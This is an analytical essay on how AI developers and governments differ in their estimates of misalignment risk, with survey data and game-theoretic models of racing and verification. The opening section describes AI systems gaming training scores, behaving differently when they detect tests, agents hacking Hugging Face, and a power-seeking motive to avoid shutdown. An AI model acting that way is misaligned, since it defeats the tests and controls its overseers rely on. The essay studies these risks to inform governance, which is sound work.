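# When rival AI developers disagree about misalignment risk: verifying competence rather than intent

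## The argument from shared interest, and where it can fail

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developers of the most capable systems include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They compete for customers and staff, while the governments of the two countries, which host nearly all such developers, compete for military and economic advantage. Many AI researchers, and several of the people who run these companies, think a badly misaligned system could one day do harm that could not be confined to one country. Rivals who share this danger may still disagree about how big it is, and some may guard against it much less well than others.

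Developers don't program the aims of a modern AI system directly. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they score what the system does and adjust it towards whatever scores well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the score is only a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. The paper cites the investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Second, the score rewards behaviour regardless of the reason for it, so systems with quite different aims can behave alike in training and then diverge when used in new settings. Testing catches less of this than one would hope, because the leading systems can often tell a test from real use and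 sometimes act differently when they do.

A misalignment catastrophe is very large, widely shared harm caused by a misaligned system, including the permanent loss of human control. For a sense of scale, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can shut the system down, so a system far more capable than people, with aims slightly off, might push them aside in pursuing those aims, even without malice.

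The rivalry between states is mostly about superintelligence, AI that would far outdo people at nearly every intellectual task. Those who want the United States to race for it argue that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. It is doubtful that China is running the same race, since Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in Beijing's public statements or actions. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

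### The argument, step by step

A hopeful line of thought starts from the fact that a misaligned system would be nobody's ally.

1. A misalignment catastrophe would hurt everyone, including whoever caused it.
2. Every developer and every state wants to avoid it.
3. So each will take adequate care with its own systems.
4. So nobody needs to police anybody else.

The first step is the strongest. A system outside all human control serves neither side, whereas a nuclear missile serves one and threatens the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of control as a "public cost", which falls on the developer and the rival alike, and allows that it could exceed anything a state could gain by winning. The second step is also hard to deny, at least as a claim about what rivals want. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind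 signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The only doubtful part of the argument is the inference marked by "so". *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, starts from the same first step but reaches the opposite of the fourth. It argues that because dangerous AI built in any country threatens all of them, states will probably accept long restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are holding back too.

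### What the trust dilemma takes for granted

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) comes closest to a worked-out version of the argument. Katzke and Futerman ask a narrower question, whether states should build superintelligence at all rather than how carefully, and they do want verification. But they use game theory to reach something close to steps three and four.

Many people picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think that a trust dilemma fits better. Each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs, from the point of view of one state, are these:

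| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state gives a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The state therefore needs little trust in its rival, and it needs even less as the gap in value between joint restraint and a joint race widens. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. They also argue that rational states would hardly need enforcement, and that two governments might win each other's trust by showing that they are reliably rational.

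All of this assumes that states are "informed and rational", and Katzke and Futerman say openly that they don't argue for that assumption. They adopt it because the case for racing already supposes rational states that understand what superintelligence could do for them, and they show that such states should not want to race. This seems a fair reply to advocates of racing, but the conclusion becomes shaky when applied to actual governments.

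An "informed" government can easily know about the military promise of superintelligence without taking the loss of control seriously. The case for racing needs only the first, but holding back for fear of misalignment needs both. Katzke and Futerman answer that a system able to defeat armies would be a mortal threat if it escaped control, and that progress fast enough to leave every rival behind would also leave little time to work out how to control it. That inference looks right, but someone in the government still has to draw it and believe it. Katzke and Futerman also argue for restraint because of the danger of war and of concentrated power at home. A government that dismisses misalignment might stay out of a race for those reasons, but they would not lead it to check its developers' models for hidden aims.

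One of their own examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence can depend on a single belief. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. If the first figure were 30%, the same government, with the same values and the same fear of China, would hold back. If it were 1%, the government would build even if it thought there was only a 2% chance that China would.

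A government with a very low estimate would also fill in the payoff table differently. If it also worried little about war or concentrated power, racing alone while the rival held back would look like plain victory, worth more than 10, and it would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma because it treats defeat by a rival as immediate and misalignment as a future possibility. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations, and which one states are in depends largely on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

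### Belief gap and competence gap

A risk estimate is the probability that a party assigns to a misalignment catastrophe, under a stated condition and over a stated period. The belief gap is the difference between two parties' estimates. Because of this gap, the third step of the argument does not follow from the second. A party may sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe, just as everyone wants to avoid an asteroid strike, and still do almost nothing because it thinks the chance is tiny. Such a party is not cheating anyone, since it believes it is taking adequate care.

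Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience with it. Public remarks from November 2026 give some idea of how widely views vary. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that month that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Neither man gave a probability, and Trump was not speaking of misalignment in particular, so the remarks don't measure how far they disagree about that risk. Still, the two seem unlikely to order the same precautions.

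Threats do not obviously solve the problem. Under one proposal, states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that came too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this works only if the main parties already share some basic beliefs, above all that pressing ahead would bring an attack. They worry, drawing on nuclear history, that there will always be someone who hasn't received the message.

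The competence gap is the difference between the care a party means to take and the care it achieves. It can make the third step fail even if everybody agrees about the risk. Game models tend to leave it out, understandably, for simplicity. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a state that chooses to cooperate always succeeds in doing so. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state either pauses for maximum safety or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it gets the level of safety it chose.

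Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable system a developer could handle safely at a given moment with the most capable system it has actually built. Development is safe as long as the second stays below the first. To keep it there, the developer must do the research that raises the safe limit, measure both levels correctly, and be able to stop when it is about to cross the limit. A developer that wants to do all of this can still get the measurement wrong, or measure correctly and find that it has no working way to stop.

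Belief and competence vary separately, which gives four combinations. The developers in these examples are invented.

| | Handles the risk well | Handles the risk badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk | It fears that its next model may hide its aims, asks outsiders to test it, learns that it misbehaves when it seems to be unobserved, and holds back the release. | It is just as worried and forbids its agents to go online during training. Then it sets up the network filter wrongly, and nobody reads the alerts. |
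| Thinks the risk small | It regards runaway AI as science fiction, but it sells to banks, so it isolates its agents, logs every action and can switch any of them off in seconds. | It holds the same opinion and gives its agents free run of its servers, because that saves the engineers time. |

A rival deciding how much to worry should give more weight to a developer's precautions (the column) than to its beliefs about misalignment (the row). If it asks only whether the other side takes misalignment seriously, it will misjudge both the developer with the broken filter and the one that sells to banks. The right-hand column also roughly matches the legal idea of negligence, which depends on the care taken rather than the belief behind it. Beliefs still matter somewhat, because the bank supplier takes its precautions against leaks and outages, and these may do nothing about a model that behaves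 well in order to pass its tests.

### Checking for accidents and checking for diversion

Nuclear energy has long needed two kinds of inspection. An inspector who looks for diversion, the secret transfer of material from power stations to weapons, counts the fuel, seals the stores and compares what she finds with what the state declared. An inspector who looks for accident risks wants to know whether the crew could shut the reactor down if the cooling failed, which even a truthful crew may be unable to do. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 happened during a safety test and involved no diversion. Proposals for checking on rivals in AI often look to arms control, where the fear is of cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes as its model the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow monitored each other's nuclear arsenals, along with Reagan's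 motto "trust, but verify". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), however, classes loss of control as an accident, like the failure of an unreliable system, and separates it from deliberate misuse. If that classification is right, honesty is not enough, because a developer can give inspectors full access and still be running a system it cannot control. The two problems do overlap in practice, since a party that knows its safety work is poor has a motive to hide the fact.

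A developer might want to help a rival that lacks ability, but not one that cheats. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues recall, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing is a little like this. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and reports that they are setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. But a government can only warn the other about an incident it has noticed, and each will have to judge for itself whether the other is applying the shared practices competently.

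## How far estimates of misalignment risk diverge, and why

In 2026, people who built or studied advanced AI put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to about one half. Their estimates rarely covered the same event over the same period, so a rival who wants to know how far beliefs differ has to establish what each figure refers to before comparing them. Much of the apparent disagreement is about wording or the value of winning, but a large gap in beliefs about the risk remains.

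### What company leaders and their staff say

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic or even existential outcome at 25%, according to ITnews' *CEO Anthropic оцінив ймовірність катастрофи від ШІ у 25%* (2026). The figure has no time span, and its scope is unclear. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that doom is inevitable and says he deeply believes in humanity's ability to prevail. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* identifies three routes to disaster in that essay: the AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Only the first is misalignment. If the 25% covers all three, Amodei's estimate for misalignment alone could be much lower.

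Meta's leaders have been vaguer. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged new safety concerns in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence" but gave no odds. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025, has long dismissed existential risk, partly because he doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence.

Employees are often blunter about the risk than their bosses. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw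 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there and at OpenAI, compared it to a coin toss. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

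Developers also publish risk ratings in system cards, the documents they release with new models to describe their tests and the risks they found. Anthropic's rating moved from "very low" to "low" between July and September 2026. This is compatible with the 25% given by its chief executive, Amodei, because the rating covers an existing model with the company's safeguards in place, while Amodei was talking mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. A rival will have more trouble interpreting the ratings themselves, because the words have no agreed probabilities attached. Going from "very low" to "low" could mean going from one in a million to one in ten thousand, or from one in a thousand to one in fifty. The direction of the change is still informative, since a company has little commercial reason to rate its own product as riskier than the last one.

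### Slowing down, in Washington and Beijing

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was not enough. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing models, though OpenAI postponed a more powerful one. The newspaper also says the Trump administration was pressing the industry to keep its technological lead over China.

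The administration's own measures fit that description fairly well. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In June the government had suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. It did so under export-control rules, which suggests it worried more about who would use the models than about whether they would escape control.

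Chinese developers and authorities seldom give probabilities, so we have to infer their position from how they rank the risks. The most useful recent document is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei contributed. It treats misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It also includes a category for catastrophic and existential risks, defined mainly as loss of control, deception and self-replication. It describes the conditions that could trigger these risks as "insufficiently understood". For harms that would be hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, capability thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

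The document shouldn't be read as Beijing's estimate, because it disclaims speaking for any country or institution, comes from a programme co-led by a Cambridge researcher, and leaves out military uses. It ranks the danger behind fraud and deepfakes, but the precautions it recommends are close to those a worried American researcher would ask for. China's official *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September 2026, also has a dedicated scheme for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

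### What surveys and panels find

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled published machine-learning researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely AI progress was to lead one day to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that was "similarly permanent and severe". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

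AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Some of the doubling may come from respondents' preference for round numbers. If most answer 5% or 10% and hardly anyone answers 7%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across this question and two variants, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

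Only about a tenth of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 round, Christiano considered the case where they were three times as likely to reply. Suppose the same were true of the later survey, and let *x* be the true share of researchers who would give at least 10%. The share among those who replied would then be 3*x* / (3*x* + 1 − *x*). Setting this equal to 51% makes *x* about 26%, so even with a bias this strong, about a quarter of the field would give at least 10%. Nobody knows the real bias, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, who now publish less.

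The same survey shows how much wording matters. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers pointed to 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answers pointed to 2098. The two questions are similar, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference. If wording can move a date that far, a difference of a few percentage points between estimates of extinction risk should carry little weight.

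A second source, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median forecast is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median forecasts rise to 1% and 10%. These forecasts include deaths from any AI-related cause, not just misalignment, and they exclude outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

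### Four disagreements that look like one

"Ten per cent" has become the standard figure in press coverage of AI risk. These are four of the claims behind it.

| Who | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 (L.A. Times) | Human extinction from AI | The next ten years | More than 10% |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% |
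| Median panel expert, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, from one kind of AI risk | 2025 to 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of experts. Its threshold for a catastrophe is low enough to include a very costly cyberattack that kills no one, so the experts could agree with the 10% and still think extinction impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that even the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because something more would have to reach the scattered survivors.

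Time spans matter just as much. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years comes to about 54% by 2100, while a 10% risk by 2100 comes to only about 1.4% over ten years. The danger probably varies, since many people expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superhuman systems, and that makes the period matter even more. Journalists easily lose track of the period. The L.A. Times article gives Hubinger's as the next decade, but the summary printed above it says "this decade", which had only three or four years left.

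Some of the disagreement is about probability. Researchers who answered the same question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave estimates ranging from 0% to 100%. They may have interpreted "severe disempowerment" differently, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the range.

Two parties can also agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about how much winning is worth. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a simple model of this, in which a party's payoff is −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing the race safely, and π for winning. If the party thinks that racing brings catastrophe with probability *p*<sub>c</sub> and victory with probability *p*<sub>w</sub>, its expected payoff from racing is π*p*<sub>w</sub> − *p*<sub>c</sub>. If two governments both put the risk at 10% and their own chance of victory at 50%, each would rather race than concede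 whenever its π is above 0.2. A government that considers victory a third as good as a catastrophe is bad would therefore race, while one that considers it a tenth as good would concede.

Amodei, for example, probably both has a high estimate of the risk and dreads an autocracy winning, though someone who watched only Anthropic's pace of work might infer a low estimate. At Davos in January 2026, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed slowing down and gave "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they couldn't, according to the Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. Roussel and colleagues' model likewise has one variable for the winner's advantage and another for the harm from losing control, so either can explain why a state races.

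Some public statements are made for effect, and these can overstate or understate the risk. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human*, suspects that frightening claims help to sell the technology as immensely powerful, and notes that Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. Coxon, quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*, makes the opposite accusation, that executives phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" and admit to more fear in private. According to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, Hubinger's warning may even have complicated Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to doubt that it was marketing. Anthropic itself reportedly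 plans to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks", but a company has legal reasons to disclose every danger it can think of before a share sale, so that warning would be weak evidence of what its directors believe.

Other published probabilities do not represent beliefs about the risk. Gan runs his model of the AI race with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and again with 25%, and states that these numbers describe scenarios. Roussel and colleagues call their 15% evidence-based, but part of their evidence is that between 38% and 51% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. That range is a share of researchers, and it doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster. A government could easily mistake either paper's figures for expert estimates of the risk.

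### Why informed people disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it." There is no record of misalignment catastrophes to count, as an insurer would count house fires. Every estimate therefore has to come from a theory of how one would happen, and people choose different theories.

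The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had the same problem. In 1942 they realised that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the ocean and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking at first that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of this. He later decided to stop the work if the calculated chance was above roughly three in a million. It came out slightly lower, and the work went on. On the drive to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at ten per cent, while Hans Bethe was sure there was no danger.

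Compton's change of heart was about values, since he went from accepting no risk to accepting a small one. The gap between his figure and Fermi's, a factor of more than 30,000, has a different source, even allowing for the joke. Polborn, who retells the episode, calls it "pure fantasy" to bound such a probability at just under three in a million. In any given physical model of the bomb, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the real uncertainty is whether the physicists had the right model.

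A little arithmetic shows how completely that uncertainty takes over. Suppose a physicist accepts the three in a million but trusts the calculation only 99%, and thinks that if it is wrong the chance of ignition is 10%. Her overall estimate is

0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand, more than 300 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A colleague who checks the same equations and trusts them 99.99% will arrive at about one in 77,000. They agree on all the physics, and no further calculation with the same model will bring them together. Distrust of this sort was reasonable at the time, too. When the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel, in 1954, it released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had taken one form of lithium in the fuel to be nearly inert.

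Forecasters who model AI risk differently largely disagree about how capable the systems will become. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI has done remarkable things in mathematics. But he thinks that today's systems improve only particular components under human direction, and that nobody has shown how a machine could keep improving itself without people. He compares this to the attempt to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many parts of a cell but no working cell. Anyone confident in that view will put the chance of losing control to a superintelligence near zero, however badly companies handle alignment. Expectations about progress also affected the expert panel's forecasts: the median figure for 2100 was five times as high when the institute told the panel to assume rapid progress. Some of the disagreement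 about danger is therefore disagreement about the pace of technology, which may be partly resolved in a few years.

People also start from different evidence. A safety researcher at a developer sees unreleased models misbehaving in internal tests, while an academic sees published papers. The World Internet Conference's analysis relies on public evaluations, incident records and expert assessments. There are many records of fraud and deepfakes but none of a permanent loss of human control, which may be part of why the analysis puts fraud and deepfakes ahead of loss of control.

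Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are mostly an average of what people have written. If so, the models' agreement doesn't make their estimate neutral. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher figures than American ones, but this is very unlikely to mean that Chinese companies are more worried.

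### Who builds, and who pays

A good record doesn't guarantee agreement either. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, compared estimates of the Shuttle's reliability in a 1986 appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which implies that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. For main engine failure alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again estimated 1 in 100,000.

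Those estimating the Shuttle's risk had past failures to count. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. It was fair to expect a crewed vehicle to do better, but hardly 4,000 times better, as the managers' estimate implied. Challenger broke up on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of a loss by then was 1 in 4,000 on the managers' estimate and about 22% on the engineers'. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011.

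Feynman offered two explanations for the NASA managers' estimate. They may have wanted to convince the government that NASA was perfect, to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they were astonishingly out of touch with their engineers. He did not claim to know which explanation was right. A rival reading a developer's published estimate faces the same uncertainty, with less access to the developer than Feynman had to NASA.

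Financial interest may also bias sincere estimates, because someone whose salary and shares depend on a product will find reassuring arguments a little more persuasive. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told her Palisade interviewer that people should be suspicious of her for this reason. Optimists are also more willing to work for AI developers. If everyone who put the risk above 10% refused to work for one, the people left building AI would have lower estimates than the field as a whole, even if nobody understated their estimate.

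Some people who worry about AI risk leave the companies, and others stay. Coxon left because he was frightened, and Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. But safety teams attract worried people, and Nanda says he stays at DeepMind only because he believes his work lowers the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, describes senior people at the companies who see themselves as the good side and think things would go worse if they stopped. Their optimism is about their own company, and they can still think the risk from everyone else's AI is very high.

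## Why the least worried developer can set the risk for all

If rivals with different risk estimates take different amounts of care, the least careful can endanger the rest, because a catastrophe caused by one developer harms all of them. Being careful usually slows development, so a developer that thinks the danger is small has less reason to do it. Once that developer speeds up, its more worried rivals may gain little safety by holding back, and they lose ground.

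### One developer at 2%, the other at 20%

Suppose two equally able developers compete, and each can be either careful or fast. Each developer's payoff is 0.5 for winning, 0 for losing without a catastrophe, and −1 if a catastrophe occurs. If both are careful, there is no risk and each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If no catastrophe occurs, a lone fast developer wins 80% of the time, while two fast developers each win half the time. The probability of catastrophe, *p*, is the same whether one or both go fast. The developers agree on everything except *p*, which the optimist puts at 2% and the pessimist at 20%, not a wide gap by the standards of the field.

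| What happens | Expected payoff | Optimist (*p* = 2%) | Pessimist (*p* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It alone goes fast | 0.4(1 − *p*) − *p* | 0.372 | 0.12 |
| Only its rival goes fast | 0.1(1 − *p*) − *p* | 0.078 | −0.12 |
| Both go fast | 0.25(1 − *p*) − *p* | 0.225 | 0 |

If both developers are careful, each expects a payoff of 0.25. The pessimist has no reason to change, since going fast alone would cut its payoff to 0.12. But the optimist expects 0.372 from going fast alone, so it goes fast. The pessimist now faces the full risk whatever it does. It expects −0.12 if it stays careful and 0 if it goes fast, because going fast raises its chance of winning from a fifth to a half. So it goes fast too, and both run a risk that the pessimist puts at 20%.

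With these payoffs, a developer will stick to an agreement to be careful only if its estimate of misalignment risk is above about 11%. Two developers with estimates of 12% and 60% could therefore both be careful, as long as they trusted each other. If the first developer's estimate fell to 10%, the agreement would collapse, however high the other's estimate was.

The optimist also ends up worse off by its own reckoning, with 0.225 instead of the 0.25 it started with. It is in a prisoner's dilemma, while the pessimist is in a trust dilemma, and both would gain from a binding pact to be careful. Mutual care is worth 0.25 to each, and a mutual race is worth 0.25 − 1.25*p*, so the pact is worth the difference, 1.25*p*. That comes to 0.025 for the optimist and 0.25 for the pessimist.

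The optimist may therefore sign an enforced pact, but it will refuse one whose inspections and delays lower its expected payoff by more than 0.025, a twentieth of the value of winning. Enforcement is needed because the optimist could gain 0.122 by cheating while its rival complied. The pessimist would give up its entire expected payoff from mutual care to secure a pact.

A worried developer could get around this by paying more than its share. If inspections cost 0.1 in total, the optimist won't pay half, but both developers are better off if the pessimist pays 0.08 and the optimist pays 0.02. However, this gives developers a reason to understate their worry, because whoever claims to be least worried pays the least.

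The example depends heavily on the assumption that a second fast developer adds no danger. Suppose each fast developer brings its own independent chance of catastrophe. The pessimist would then put the risk of a mutual race at 36% and expect −0.20 from joining it. Staying careful gives it −0.12, so it would let the optimist race alone. The optimist's project therefore always endangers its rival, but it leads the rival to race only if the rival thinks joining adds little danger.

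### Polborn's model of the most reckless player

Polborn's model extends the problem to any number of players and any degree of care. Each player *i* chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, a level *x*<sub>i</sub>. For AI, this is roughly how much the system may do without human approval. Looser systems are stronger competitors. Somewhere there is a level that triggers a catastrophe if anybody reaches it, but nobody knows where. *F*(*x*) is the probability that level *x* is already too loose. Player *i* expects

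*U*<sub>i</sub> = [1 − *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>)] × *w*<sub>i</sub> × π<sub>i</sub> − *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>), where *w*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> / Σ*x*<sub>j</sub><sup>α</sup>.

Here *x*<sub>max</sub> is the loosest level that anyone has chosen, π<sub>i</sub> is the value player *i* places on winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that player's chance of winning if all goes well. The exponent α measures how much a small advantage matters. When α is close to zero, the contest is a lottery, and when it is very large, the loosest player almost certainly wins.

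The formula shows why every player ends up at the same level. A player below *x*<sub>max</sub> can loosen its restrictions up to that point and raise its chance of winning without changing *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>). It therefore has a reason to loosen them even if it values winning only a little.

Suppose all the players sit at a common level of restraint. Nobody gains by tightening alone, so the only threat is that someone will loosen further. The player with the largest π has the most to gain from loosening, so the arrangement holds if and only if that player is content to stay. The most reckless player therefore sets the level of restraint for the group, regardless of what the others prefer.

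Strictly speaking, the least worried developer sets only an upper limit on the group's restraint. No restraint is always stable too, because a developer surrounded by reckless rivals can't reduce the danger by being careful. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in treating the safest stable level as the natural one to settle on. That seems optimistic for rivals who barely talk to each other.

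If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe at this safest level depends only on α, the largest π and the number of players. The figures below apply Polborn's formula to players who think winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad.

| Number of players | Small edge matters moderately (α = 3) | Small edge matters greatly (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
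| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Two rivals are the worst case. With many competitors, a slight loosening is unlikely to beat them all, so it brings little benefit, while the harm to a player who dies in a catastrophe is the same however many others die too. Polborn proves the result for prizes no larger than the harm (π of at most 1), but it isn't guaranteed for larger prizes. A developer with no rival would have no reason to take the risk.

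Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In his main calibration, developers put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The results differ because the two models assume different sources of danger. In Gan's model, the danger is the sum of what all the developers do, so with more of them, each is responsible for a smaller part and takes less account of it. In Polborn's, it comes entirely from the loosest system. If a single escaped system could do irreversible harm, Polborn's model seems closer to reality for that danger, though nobody can say with much confidence.

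The players in Polborn's model all believe the same *F* and differ only in how much they want to win. Differing beliefs make the result considerably worse. In the example with two players and α = 3, a player stops loosening when it thinks the risk has reached 6.7%. If both players thought the technology was twice as dangerous, each would loosen half as far and they would still run a 6.7% risk.

But suppose only one developer changes its mind, and now thinks every step is ten times as dangerous as its rival does. The rival still stops at what it considers a 6.7% risk, which the worried developer puts at 67%. The worried developer matches its rival anyway, because lagging behind would not make it any safer. The rival considers itself fairly prudent and may want to win no more than anyone else does. It sets the common level of risk only because its estimate is the lowest.

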